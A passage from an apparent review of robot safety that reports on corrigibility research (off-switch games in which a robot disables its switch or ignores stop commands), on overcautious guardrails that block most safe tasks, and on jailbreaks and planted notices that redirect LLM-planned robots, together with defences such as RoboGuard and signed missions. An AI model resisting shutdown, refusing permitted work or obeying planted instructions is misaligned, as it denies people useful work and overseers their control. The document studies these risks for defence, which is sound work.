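4. A checker turns the planner's proposal into a sequence of actions and runs it through an automaton built from the specification. An automaton is a simple machine that changes state with each action. If it finishes in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead. If it doesn't, the checker replaces the plan with one that satisfies the specification.

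Suppose a person is standing in region 3 of the map, and the isolated model writes G ¬goto(region 3), where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". If the planner proposes visiting regions 1, 2 and 3, the automaton accepts the first two moves and rejects the last. The checker receives only the list of moves, so its result doesn't depend on how somebody got the planner to propose them.

Because the map changes as the robot explores, the rules change too. In one run, the researchers told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard generated a rule that stopped the robot from approaching them.

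Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checker's output always satisfies the specification, whatever the planner proposes. Like the theorem about safety filters, their result holds regardless of the planner's goals, but it does not guarantee that the specification is right.

They tested 70 harmful prompts in three kinds of simulated surroundings, with these results:

| Type of request | Succeeded without RoboGuard | Succeeded with RoboGuard |
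|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request in a ready-made disguise | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated attack | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated attack with a full view of RoboGuard's workings | not tested | 5.2% |

RoboGuard did not interfere with any of ten safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, the automated attack succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. Because the test used only 35 prompts, RoboGuard's true failure rate could still be as high as 8%.

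The remaining failures came from the isolated model, which sometimes wrote an inadequate specification. It could miss, for example, that a hammer is a possible weapon. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step, successful attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard therefore still depends on a model's good judgement, although the attacker cannot talk to that model. The isolation is incomplete, though, because the map comes from the robot's own sensors. The researchers accept that a badly corrupted map would cause safety failures.

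Taheri and colleagues later retested RoboGuard on the same 70 harmful behaviours to compare it with their own plain-language method. Attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time, and 10% of the time when the attacker could see RoboGuard's rules and decisions. Every harmful plan that got through in their tests resulted from a faulty rule. In the example of the oven left on with its door open, the isolated model had written a rule against switching the oven *off*, and the checker correctly enforced it.

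RoboGuard had more trouble with the researchers' long instructions, which mixed harmless and harmful parts. It handled only 16.5% of them correctly, compared with 83.5% for the researchers' own method. It let the harmful parts through in 9.3% of cases, so most of its errors left useful work undone but caused no harm.

### Six guardrails around the same robot

Developers usually test a guardrail on their own examples, which makes the published figures hard to compare. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, put six guardrails around the same simulated household robot. They used 300 harmful instructions, each under five kinds of attack, and 300 safe tasks. The harmful instructions covered ten types of danger, including fire, electric shock and poisoning. These are the results for four of the guardrails when GPT-4o planned the robot's actions:

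| Guardrail | Attacks that ended in harm | Safe instructions blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | none | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules, checked before each action) | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (trained classifier that reads the plan) | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard (classifier trained on hazards to robots' surroundings, reads the plan) | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
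| RoboSafe (rules written by a language model, checked before each action) | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it did so by blocking nearly everything. A robot that did nothing would have scored better on the first measure and only slightly worse on the last. MADRA, which has several language models debate each instruction, came second on preventing harm, at 13.4%.

With RoboGuard in place, 23.9% of attacks ended in harm, about ten times the rate in its developers' own tests. Household work involves more kinds of object and more ways to cause damage than driving between rooms, and the isolated model has to turn general rules into a specific prohibition for each. RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of attacks, but Wang and colleagues credit its replanning with halving the harm. Those interventions can't fully explain the result, because harm fell by 24 percentage points.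 The count of interventions may have missed some of the replanning.

The classifiers did worse when they were also given the robot's camera image. Harm rose from 21.2% to 34.1% with Llama Guard and from 19.6% to 31.2% with EMBGuard. This is surprising, since the danger of a request often depends on what is in the room. Wang and colleagues suggest that the image, which mostly shows ordinary household objects, weakens the effect of warning signs in the words. With the image, Llama Guard also blocked fewer safe instructions, 11.7% instead of 21.7%. This fits their explanation, because the classifier became more permissive overall without getting better at telling harmful plans from safe ones.

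Checks on meaning are also slow. RoboGuard's own processing took 7.6 seconds per task and RoboSafe's took 22.8, while AgentSpec's fixed rules took almost no time.

The guardrails ranked in the same order on a combined score when a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did the planning. However, that score gives speed and preventing harm equal weight, and a family with a toddler might want preventing harm to count for more. Both planners are also well behind the best models of late 2026, so the comparison is better evidence about the guardrails than about how easily an attacker could mislead a current robot.

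### A safe delivery to the wrong room

All these guardrails check whether an action is harmful. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a case that such a check would miss. An operator sends a hospital robot to take a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a notice saying that the station has closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The robot changes its plan and drives there without touching anyone. This would pass a safety check, but the operator never authorised the change of destination, and a nurse at Station 101 may be waiting for the medicine.

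The same gap appears when a robot safely picks up the wrong container, or films an office it only had to drive past. AuthGuard-R deals with such cases by fixing the robot's authority before it sets out:

1. Software turns the operator's request into a structured mission. It names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, any limits on speed or force, and the time at which the mission expires. If the request is ambiguous, the software asks.
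2. The operator checks the mission and adds a digital signature. Nobody can alter the mission afterwards without invalidating the signature, and only the holder of the operator's secret key can make a new one.
3. The language model plans the work and proposes actions. The system treats it as untrusted, however well its makers trained it.
4. An *authorisation gate* compares each proposed action with the signed mission, using ordinary program code with no language model in it.
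5. A separate *safety gate* checks whether the action is physically safe. The robot acts only if both gates accept.

Write Π_M(s, t) for the set of actions that mission M permits in state s at time t, and let S(s, a) equal 1 if action a is safe in that state. The rule is then

$$\text{execute } a \iff a \in \Pi_M(s,t) \;\text{ and }\; S(s,a)=1$$

If both gates work correctly, every action the robot carries out is authorised and safe.

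The system also labels each piece of information with its source, and the label determines what that information may change. A trusted position sensor can update the robot's location. The planner can use text from the camera to identify a closed corridor, but not to change the destination. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator can sign a new mission for Station 103, and the gate will accept it.

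This separation matters more as robots gain long-term memory. Liu and colleagues warn that a stored instruction can turn a brief attack into a lasting one, and they found little research on protecting a robot's memory. The tea robot might keep following the note on the fridge even after somebody had thrown the note away. A signed mission limits this risk, because nothing in the robot's memory can add to its authority.

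Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 trials in which planted information contradicted the signed mission, using two small language models as planners. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted change in 23 of its 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The authorisation gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. In a separate test, the researchers wrote eleven unauthorised but physically harmless actions by hand. The safety gate alone let all eleven through, as the researchers had intended, while the two gates together stopped all eleven and accepted seven legitimate actions.

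The evaluation was small, and the researchers call it preliminary. No robot moved, even in simulation, and seven legitimate actions are far too few to show how often the gate would wrongly block one. The perfect score is also unsurprising, because a program that compares a destination with a signed list ought to reject every mismatch. Writing the list is harder. In an early run, the mission omitted the condition that the robot should return to base only when its battery was low, so the gate accepted the planner's decision to send it back without good reason.

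A signed mission suits a delivery, which has one package and one destination, better than it suits a home robot's chores. Someone who says "tidy the living room" has not decided which objects the robot may touch, and would soon tire of approving a list. A household version might require signatures only for a few important permissions, such as leaving the house, recording video or handing over medicine.

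### False alarms and the stop button

Someone who only wants to stop the robot can use a false warning instead of getting a dangerous plan past its guardrails. A false warning can have exactly the same wording as a real one. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) found in simulated tests that prompts telling a robot's language model to ignore false alarms also made it ignore real ones.

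An emergency stop should therefore work without the language model, through a button or sensor that acts directly on the motors or triggers a trusted fallback policy. The model then doesn't have to act on every shouted warning, because a person in danger has another way to stop the robot. Steinberg and Gal also recommend checking who is speaking before the words reach the model. This check suits orders to act better than orders to stop, since the person who sees that the robot is about to hurt someone may be a visitor whose voice it doesn't recognize. A false stop usually only wastes some time, although a robot holding a hot pan needs somewhere safe to put it down.

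### Matching the protection to the threat

Enforced limits are the best protection against an instruction to do harm, because they hold whatever anyone tells the planner, but they only cover harms that somebody has listed. Authentication doesn't help if the person giving the order is entitled to give it, since an angry owner can still sign a harmful mission.

A robot needs to authenticate instructions because a planted one may lead to an action that breaks no limit. Good intentions help little here and could even make things worse. A robot that wants the nurse to have the medicine has a reason to follow the notice about Station 103, and if the notice is genuine, the operator would want it to. The robot needs to know who wrote the notice, which it cannot work out from knowing what people value.

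Correct intent matters most when an authorised person asks for something harmful that no rule mentions. In one test, Taheri and colleagues gave a robot an instruction to take a carbon monoxide detector off its outlet and put it on a closet shelf. Moving a small object to a shelf breaks no limit on force or distance, and the owner of the house could have authorised it. RoboGuard's isolated model had produced a rule against switching the detector off but none against moving it, so the plan went through. Stopping the plan requires some part of the system to understand what the detector is for and care whether the people in the house survive. That understanding is safest in a model that the person making the request cannot argue with.

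## How much useful work do limits cost?

In Wang and colleagues' household tests, the guardrail that prevented the most harm also blocked 91% of safe instructions. Critics of control consider this typical. They argue that limits designed for the worst case keep robots from doing enough to be worth having, and that frustrated owners will switch the limits off. Defenders reply that a well-computed safety filter intervenes only at the last moment when it can still prevent harm.

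*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) supports the defenders of limits with a proof about a robot that learns by trial and error behind a perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe action and no safe one. The robot never fails during training, and learning methods that converge without the filter still converge with it. The finished policy does the task as well as the best policy that never fails. In simulated tests, the filtered policies broke no limits during training and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered ones.

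The proof compares the filtered policy with the best safe policy, which may itself achieve very little. If V* is the highest expected reward in each case, then

$$V^*_{\text{filtered}} = V^*_{\text{safe}} \le V^*_{\text{unlimited}}$$

A perfect filter prevents no useful work beyond what the limit itself rules out, but the limit can still rule out a lot. If engineers assume that anyone nearby might lunge at the robot, the best safe policy may be to stay shut away and do no work. The proof about perfect filters also assumes that the robot's surroundings follow fixed rules, whereas people change their behavior once they know how a robot reacts.

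### Where overcaution comes from

Robots lose some useful work because of pessimism about people. Bajcsy and Fisac note that engineers without good models of human behaviour have traditionally assumed the worst, which makes machines overcautious even when everyone behaves normally. For example, if a robot needs one second and 1 metre to stop, and a person might sprint towards it at 5 metres per second, it must start braking when they are 6 metres apart, which is more than the length of most kitchens.

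Margins also add up. A robot half a metre wide fits through a 90-centimetre doorway with 20 centimetres to spare on each side. If the planner allows 20 centimetres on each side for sensor error and the filter allows another 20 for the same error, the robot needs a gap of 1.3 metres and can't use the doorway. Kim and colleagues' proposed conservatism allocation is meant to keep margins from adding up in this way.

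A weak fallback policy shrinks the safe set too. If the tea robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared without spilling, and it has 1 metre of clear floor ahead, it cannot safely exceed 1.4 metres per second. With a lid on the mug, it could brake twice as hard and safely travel at up to 2 metres per second.

### The robot that freezes

A robot that makes pessimistic assumptions about people can stop moving in a crowd. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, a 2015 study, describes the "freezing robot problem", in which the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres.

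Suppose people are scattered at random across a station concourse, with one person for every 10 square metres, and each might walk in any direction at 1.5 metres per second. Within two seconds, each could reach any point in a circle of about 28 square metres. The share of the floor that nobody could reach is

$$e^{-\rho A} = e^{-0.1 \times 28.3} \approx 6\%$$

where ρ is the number of people per square metre and A is the area each could reach. A few isolated patches of floor do not make a path. If the robot plans only one second ahead, 49% of the floor is free, but it may then miss dangers that it needs two seconds to avoid.

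Overcaution can reduce a robot's performance before the robot freezes completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites a threefold drop in performance at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and gives the example of a self-driving car creeping across a junction. Robots can also be too incautious. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a simulated factory robot kept about a metre from people when there were ten pedestrians. In thicker crowds, no route stayed outside everyone's personal space, so the robot passed closer to people to keep moving. With 50 pedestrians, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run.

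*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) argues that a robot can freeze even if it predicts each person's path perfectly, unless its planner also models how people and robots make room for each other. A line of people walking towards the robot, for example, may leave no gap until somebody steps aside. A 2015 study had tested this idea in 488 runs through real crowds. A planner that modelled cooperation did about as well as human remote operators at densities of nearly 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the one that did.

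But people do not always cooperate. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 participants built block towers while a robot crossed their 3.5-metre-square workspace. People did significantly less to avoid the robot than it did to avoid them, especially at the site with the smaller robot. Predicting their movements better on average did not make the teams more productive. Teams were more productive with a robot that ignored people entirely than with either of the two that modelled cooperation, but its speed was limited to 0.3 metres per second, and a faster robot that ignored people could be dangerous.

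### Guessing where people are going

If the concourse robot could tell each person's direction to within 30 degrees either side, each person could reach only a sixth of the circle, and 62% of the floor would be free. Limits therefore prevent less useful work when a robot understands people better, so control engineers have a reason to want some of what alignment researchers study.

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, tested a filter that uses such guesses. A simulated car meets someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider, heading for one of nine places. The car updates its probabilities as the person moves, and the filter guards only against movements that fit a sufficiently likely hypothesis:

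$$\hat U = \bigcup_{\theta:\; b(\theta)\ge \epsilon} U_\theta$$

Here b(θ) is the probability of hypothesis θ, U_θ is the set of movements possible under it, and ε is a cut-off, set at 0.2 for the choice between pedestrian and Segway rider. Once the probability of the Segway hypothesis falls below the cut-off, the car no longer has to allow for someone moving at 8 metres per second.

In 1,000 trials against an opponent trained to cause failures, the car stayed safe 94.3% of the time and completed its task 99.8% of the time. With a filter that made no such guesses, it stayed safe 77.7% of the time and completed its task 37.6% of the time. An exact worst-case filter should not have been less safe, but both filters were neural-network approximations, so the comparison doesn't show that guessing is safer in principle.

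A wrong guess removes the protection when the car needs it. In a further 20,000 trials, the person moved outside the predicted set in 475, and 338 of those (71%) ended unsafely, compared with 0.5% of the other trials. The opponent had learned to move ambiguously, which kept the car unsure who it was dealing with. Hu therefore trained a classifier to recognise situations where the guesses were likely to fail, so that the car could hand over to a human driver or a more cautious filter. The classifier rejected about 5% of situations. In 20,000 trials starting from accepted situations, failures fell from 438 to 107, of which 101 still involved a wrong guess.

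The true goal may also be missing from the robot's list. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a robot expects a person to walk to one of two places, but she walks straight between them. A standard Bayesian predictor gives too little probability to her real path, and the robot collides with her. The paper's alternative uses probabilities only to discard very unlikely movements and treats the rest as equally possible. The robot then keeps clear of the middle path too, without guarding against everything she could physically do.

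Other methods adjust their caution to the quality of the prediction. The filter in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) keeps the robot farther from people when its predictions of what they will do are less certain. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) applies calibrated predictions to robot arms instead of assuming that every part of a person's body might move at top speed. All these methods give up a valuable advantage of worst-case reasoning, which, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out, needs no accurate prediction of behaviour provided that people stay within the assumed bounds.

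### Learning behind a filter

A policy trained behind a filter may come to depend on it. Suppose the tea robot drives straight at the toddler and the filter brakes. The outcome is exactly the same as if the robot had chosen to brake, so it doesn't learn that driving at her was a bad idea. Researchers call this *action aliasing*, because many proposed actions lead to the same executed one.

The policy can also learn to avoid interventions if they reduce its reward. For example, if a robot loses ten seconds whenever the filter stops it, it has a reason to go around the toddler. *FAITH* (2026) relies on this effect and adds no safety term to the task reward. But because the policy learns what works with the filter in place, it may learn to exploit some interventions rather than avoid them.

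Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, show how well this can work. They first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make a four-legged robot fall, leave the field or cause a collision. With that filter in place, they then trained the robot to play a game in which it had to reach the other end of a small field. It won more simulated games than robots trained with eight other safe-learning methods. In hardware tests, it was bold enough to feint past a human opponent and score. The same filter stayed in place during play, as it must if the robot's policy has come to depend on it.

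A safety filter that intervenes only at the edge of the safe set can still make a robot unpleasant to work beside. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns that the robot may brake abruptly or perform worse when its planner repeatedly generates unsafe movements, and recommends building safety into the planner early.

### Teaching the filter to the policy

Some researchers want a policy that learns from the filter and then works without it. *CBF-RL* (2025) uses a filter during training and adds a reward for staying away from the boundary. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) describes such a method for teams of robots. A filter for a whole team needs every robot's position and proposed action. For 20 robots, running the filter took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available at each step, while the learned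 policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot and used only that robot's own observations.

Their training has three parts:

1. Simulated robots learn behind a central filter, which prevents collisions during training.
2. The learning method evaluates only the actions that the robots carried out, so it cannot overrate an unsafe proposal that the filter corrected.
3. The software generates artificial near-collision states, which robots behind a filter rarely reach. It runs the filter on each one and trains the policy to copy the resulting action. This step is called *distillation*.

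They also prove how far a small copying error can take a robot. Let h be the filter's barrier function, α the constant that limits how fast h may fall, and ν the most by which the policy ever breaks that limit. For robots that can change velocity at once and start in the safe set,

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h - \nu \quad\Rightarrow\quad h \ge -\frac{\nu}{\alpha} \;\text{ at all times}$$

If α is 1 per second and ν is 0.05 metres per second, a robot can cross the boundary by at most 5 centimetres, so it will not hit anything if the boundary lies 10 centimetres short of contact. Errors do not accumulate, because the condition requires a stronger correction the further the robot strays. But the training loss measures the average error on the distillation states, so it is weak evidence of the error in situations unlike them.

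These results are for robots with momentum that trained in teams of three and then ran without the filter, first among four obstacles and then in teams of 16 among two:

| Training behind the filter | Runs with a collision, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Runs with a collision, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
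| Learning only from executed actions | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Both | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

The first row shows how heavily a policy can depend on its filter. The last row shows that the three-robot teams missed about 7% of their goals because of safety. Most of that loss came from the limit itself, since robots using the filter reached only 95% of goals in these crowded scenes.

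Policies that used only local observations had no collisions in 1,800 simulated runs across all the training settings. CBF-RL, a method designed for single robots, did nearly as well with one robot but had collisions in up to 44% of runs with three. Gadipudi and colleagues also flew teams of three and five small drones without a filter, and every drone reached its goal without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

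For a single home robot, it may be better to distil the filter into its policy and leave the filter switched on. The distilled policy would trigger the filter less often, and the filter would still protect people if a later update or an intruder changed the policy.

### The Tempe crash

Overcaution can also cause harm indirectly, when designers weaken a limit to avoid false alarms. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different moments. It discarded the history of her movement each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict her path.

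With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response. By the time the pause ended, braking could no longer prevent the crash. The system was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 kilometres per hour. By a rough calculation, braking hard immediately instead of pausing would have more than halved that speed.

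The pause was one of several failures. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and investigators gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Uber removed the pause after the crash. Critics of limits can point out that false alarms were troublesome enough for engineers to suppress braking. Defenders can answer that the engineers needed to improve the car's perception and prediction, and that suppressing its response left its mistakes uncorrected.

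### What to measure

Three measurements would show how much useful work a robot's limits prevent. The simplest is the number of interventions per hour, but Pandya and colleagues note that a high rate isn't necessarily bad, because a good safety filter has to intervene often when the robot's policy is poor.

The second measure is the share of interventions that were unnecessary. Researchers can estimate it in simulation by returning to each intervention, allowing the blocked action, and checking whether the best available recovery would still have prevented harm. Even an accurate filter may do badly on this measure. Suppose a robot proposes 10,000 actions an hour, of which ten are dangerous, and its filter catches all ten but also blocks 1% of the safe ones. About 100 of its roughly 110 interventions each hour will be unnecessary.

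A filter that raises few false alarms can still miss many dangerous actions. In a simulated driving test, Pandya and colleagues' filter wrongly rejected only 1% of the actions from which recovery was possible, compared with 94% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. But their filter recognised only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback would fail to recover.

The third and most important measurement is task success at equal harm. Researchers would adjust each system until it caused the same rate of injury, then compare how much work the robots completed. They would have to state the crowd density, which *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) says many demonstrations fail to report. They should also count the time people lose. Stratton and colleagues found that people moved faster when the robot took longer routes, so a robot can look efficient while slowing the people who have to walk around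 it.

To separate the causes of overcaution, researchers could also replay recorded human movements in simulation and give the filter each person's actual future path. If the robot completed far more work at the same level of harm, most of the lost work would be due to uncertainty about what people will do, and better models of people could reduce that loss. If it completed little more, engineers should look at the margins, the fallback policy and the limit itself.

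## Will the robot accept being stopped?

When a robot's limits don't cover a danger and its goal is wrong, people still need to be able to stop it. Control engineers assume that a stop button works whenever someone presses it, but alignment researchers reply that a capable robot with a fixed goal has a reason to keep people from pressing it. A robot that scores points only for delivering tea can't score any once it is off, so it has this reason even without a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell's version of the argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that expected to be stopped could score more by delivering tea when nobody was near the button.

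Others have argued that a machine will resist being stopped only if somebody programs it to protect itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a small model to work out when a robot would have a reason to resist.

### The off-switch game

The game has one person and one robot, and the robot moves first. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's purpose is to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure what that is.

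Suppose a tidying robot is about to throw out a pile of papers. With a probability of 0.6 they are junk, and clearing them is worth 10 points to her. With a probability of 0.4 they include a document she needs, and she loses 20 points. Switching off is worth nothing either way. If she always knows which papers matter, the robot's options are worth:

$$\text{act: } 0.6(10)+0.4(-20)=-2 \qquad \text{switch off: } 0 \qquad \text{wait: } 0.6(10)+0.4(0)=6$$

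Waiting is best because she stops the robot only when stopping it helps her. If she makes the wrong choice one time in five, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20, or 3.2 points, which is still better than the alternatives. But a robot that is certain the papers are junk expects 10 points from acting and only 8 from waiting, so it has a reason to disable its switch.

| Robot's confidence that the papers are junk | Act | Switch off | Wait, if she errs one time in five |
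|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 8 |

If the person errs this often, the robot stops waiting once it is more than 89% sure. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) analyses a similar version, with a fixed chance that the person chooses rationally. In the original version, the person errs less often when more is at stake.

In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

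$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where U is what the action is worth to her and π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead. If she never errs, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help or might harm her. Her decision then works like free information. This depends on her choice reflecting what the action is worth. If she pressed the button at random half the time, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

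Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes not defer. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give its passenger an off switch. They also found that a builder cannot solve the problem by making the robot less sure than its evidence warrants, because such a robot does less useful work, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

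Later papers relaxed the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows the robot any beliefs and the human any pattern of error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people make mistakes, a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch.

The case is harder when the robot knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies this case, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the result as showing that private information can lead even an aligned robot to resist shutdown. Suppose the robot has read the papers and knows they are junk, but the woman has not and still thinks there is a 40% chance that she needs one. To her, the plan is worth −2 on average, so she will switch the robot off. Waiting is therefore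 worth 0 to the robot and acting is worth 10. She gains from its disobedience if it has read the papers correctly, but it would disobey in the same way if it had misread them, and she cannot tell which is true in time.

### What obedience costs

A self-driving car should give up control to an owner who takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches it to manual by accident. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Should Robots be Obedient?* to argue that complete obedience has a drawback. In the game with the papers, an obedient robot whose owner errs one time in five earns 3.2 points on average. A robot that had learned exactly what she values would earn 6, by overruling her each time she was wrong.

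Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on its best estimate of a person's preferences does at least as well as one that follows every order. The two do equally well only if the person never gives a mistaken order. As the first robot learns more about the person's preferences, it comes to follow only the orders that are right.

The proof assumes the robot has the right model of the person. In simulations, robots whose models left out some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still learned to do well. A builder who is unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

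Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders even if it disagrees with them. For each one, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action with that order as its only evidence. If its features are right, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, the robot concludes that it doesn't understand the person and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check helped robots with missing features and did no harm to the others. Milli and colleagues advise builders to "err on the side of obedience" for now.

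### A robot that is sure and wrong

The argument from uncertainty is weakest when the robot's beliefs are wrong, which is also when the stop button is most needed. Suppose pressing the button only sends a message, and the robot's software decides how to respond. A robot that was 60% sure the papers were junk will be only 27% sure after a press from someone who errs one time in five. Throwing them out then has an expected value of about −11.8 points, so the robot stops. A robot that was 99% sure will still be 96% sure after the same press. Throwing them out then has an expected value of about 8.8 points, so the robot treats the press as a mistake and carries on.

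*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can make a robot permanently ignore instructions to stop. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) In Carey's example, a safe action is always worth 1 point, while a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person values. In one robot in ten, a sign error makes the robot score the −50 outcome as +54. That robot takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it, because it expects to gain at least 2 points. Across all robots, this leads to a loss of 50 points one time in 20, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points, more than the robots can earn.

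A shutdown command that the robot may ignore does not help, because the faulty robot ignores it. If the builders hard-code the robot to obey, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that takes the other one. She then earns 0.9 points on average. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which the command does not work, the faulty robot takes that route and the losses return.

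Carey also considers rewarding the robot for stopping. A large reward makes even properly working robots shut themselves down. A reward equal to what the robot would have received by carrying on is better, but it works only if avoiding the button leaves the robot worse off. The robot will avoid the button if it gains even slightly by doing so, for instance by using the button's parts for another purpose.

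A supporter of alignment can answer that checks like Milli and colleagues' would catch many such errors. Carey replies with the example of a robot that cannot tell two actions apart. It sees the person choose the good action every time and predicts her choices perfectly, but always carries out the bad one itself. Even a robot without a bug may not learn a person's goal by watching her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action suits two goals equally, seeing a perfectly rational person take it cannot make the robot certain which goal she has. If the robot strongly favoured the wrong goal at the start, it may go on favouring it.

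Carey concludes that a robot needs a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that can override everything else. The rest of the robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid it. The first requirement is a job for control engineers, and the second is an alignment problem.

### Accepting a stop without doubt

Some researchers try to meet the second requirement without relying on uncertainty. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Such an agent tries to do well in whatever time it has but does nothing to get more. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that it need not be uncertain about its goals.

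Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues that trained agents this way in a grid world. The agents collected coins and could step on a button that delayed their own shutdown. They learned to collect coins efficiently and to choose short and long runs about equally often. Thorstad objects that this wastes value, because an agent may pass up any number of coins by choosing a short run. Similarly, a home robot might be as likely to let its battery die halfway through washing the dishes as to recharge it.

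Another method ranks the robot's aims in strict order, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh keeping the off switch working. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of such aims guarantees that the robot accepts correction, even in the version of the off-switch game with private information. A strict ranking works much like a control engineer's constraint, but it is part of the objective, so a sign error could corrupt it too. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown. This avoids the off-switch game's weakness of assuming that the robot is already trying to serve the person.

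### Cutting the power

Control engineers have a more direct answer. They make the button cut power to the motors without relying on the software, so the robot stops just as quickly whether or not it is certain of its goal. ABB, a maker of industrial robots, defines an emergency stop in one of its manuals as a state that takes precedence over all other robot controls. The stop removes power from the motors and must be reset by hand. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, describes a related device for people who work close to a robot. The worker holds a switch in its middle position, and the robot stops if she lets go or clenches her hand.

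Stopping a machine takes more than removing its power, however. Universal Robots' *Glossary* distinguishes three categories of stop:

- **Category 0** cuts power immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its planned path.
- **Category 1** brings the robot to a halt along its planned path and then cuts power.
- **Category 2** brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power available.

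For the tea robot, a category 0 stop would throw hot tea across the kitchen. A category 1 stop from 1 metre per second could take half a metre without spilling any tea, but a gripper that needs power to hold on might then drop the mug. After a category 2 stop, the robot can keep holding the mug level, but a software fault could still move the arm. Some machines also store energy, and OSHA warns that an arm can drop on a worker when a hydraulic line loses pressure.

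Legged robots are harder to stop safely. According to Rainbow Robotics' *emergency stop procedures*, the emergency stop button on the company's four-legged robot makes every joint stiffly resist movement instead of letting the legs go limp. The procedures also advise users to allow about a metre for a safety stop on flat ground. A humanoid needs active control to stay upright, and Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting its power may cause a fall more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. ISO has a draft standard for robots that balance themselves.

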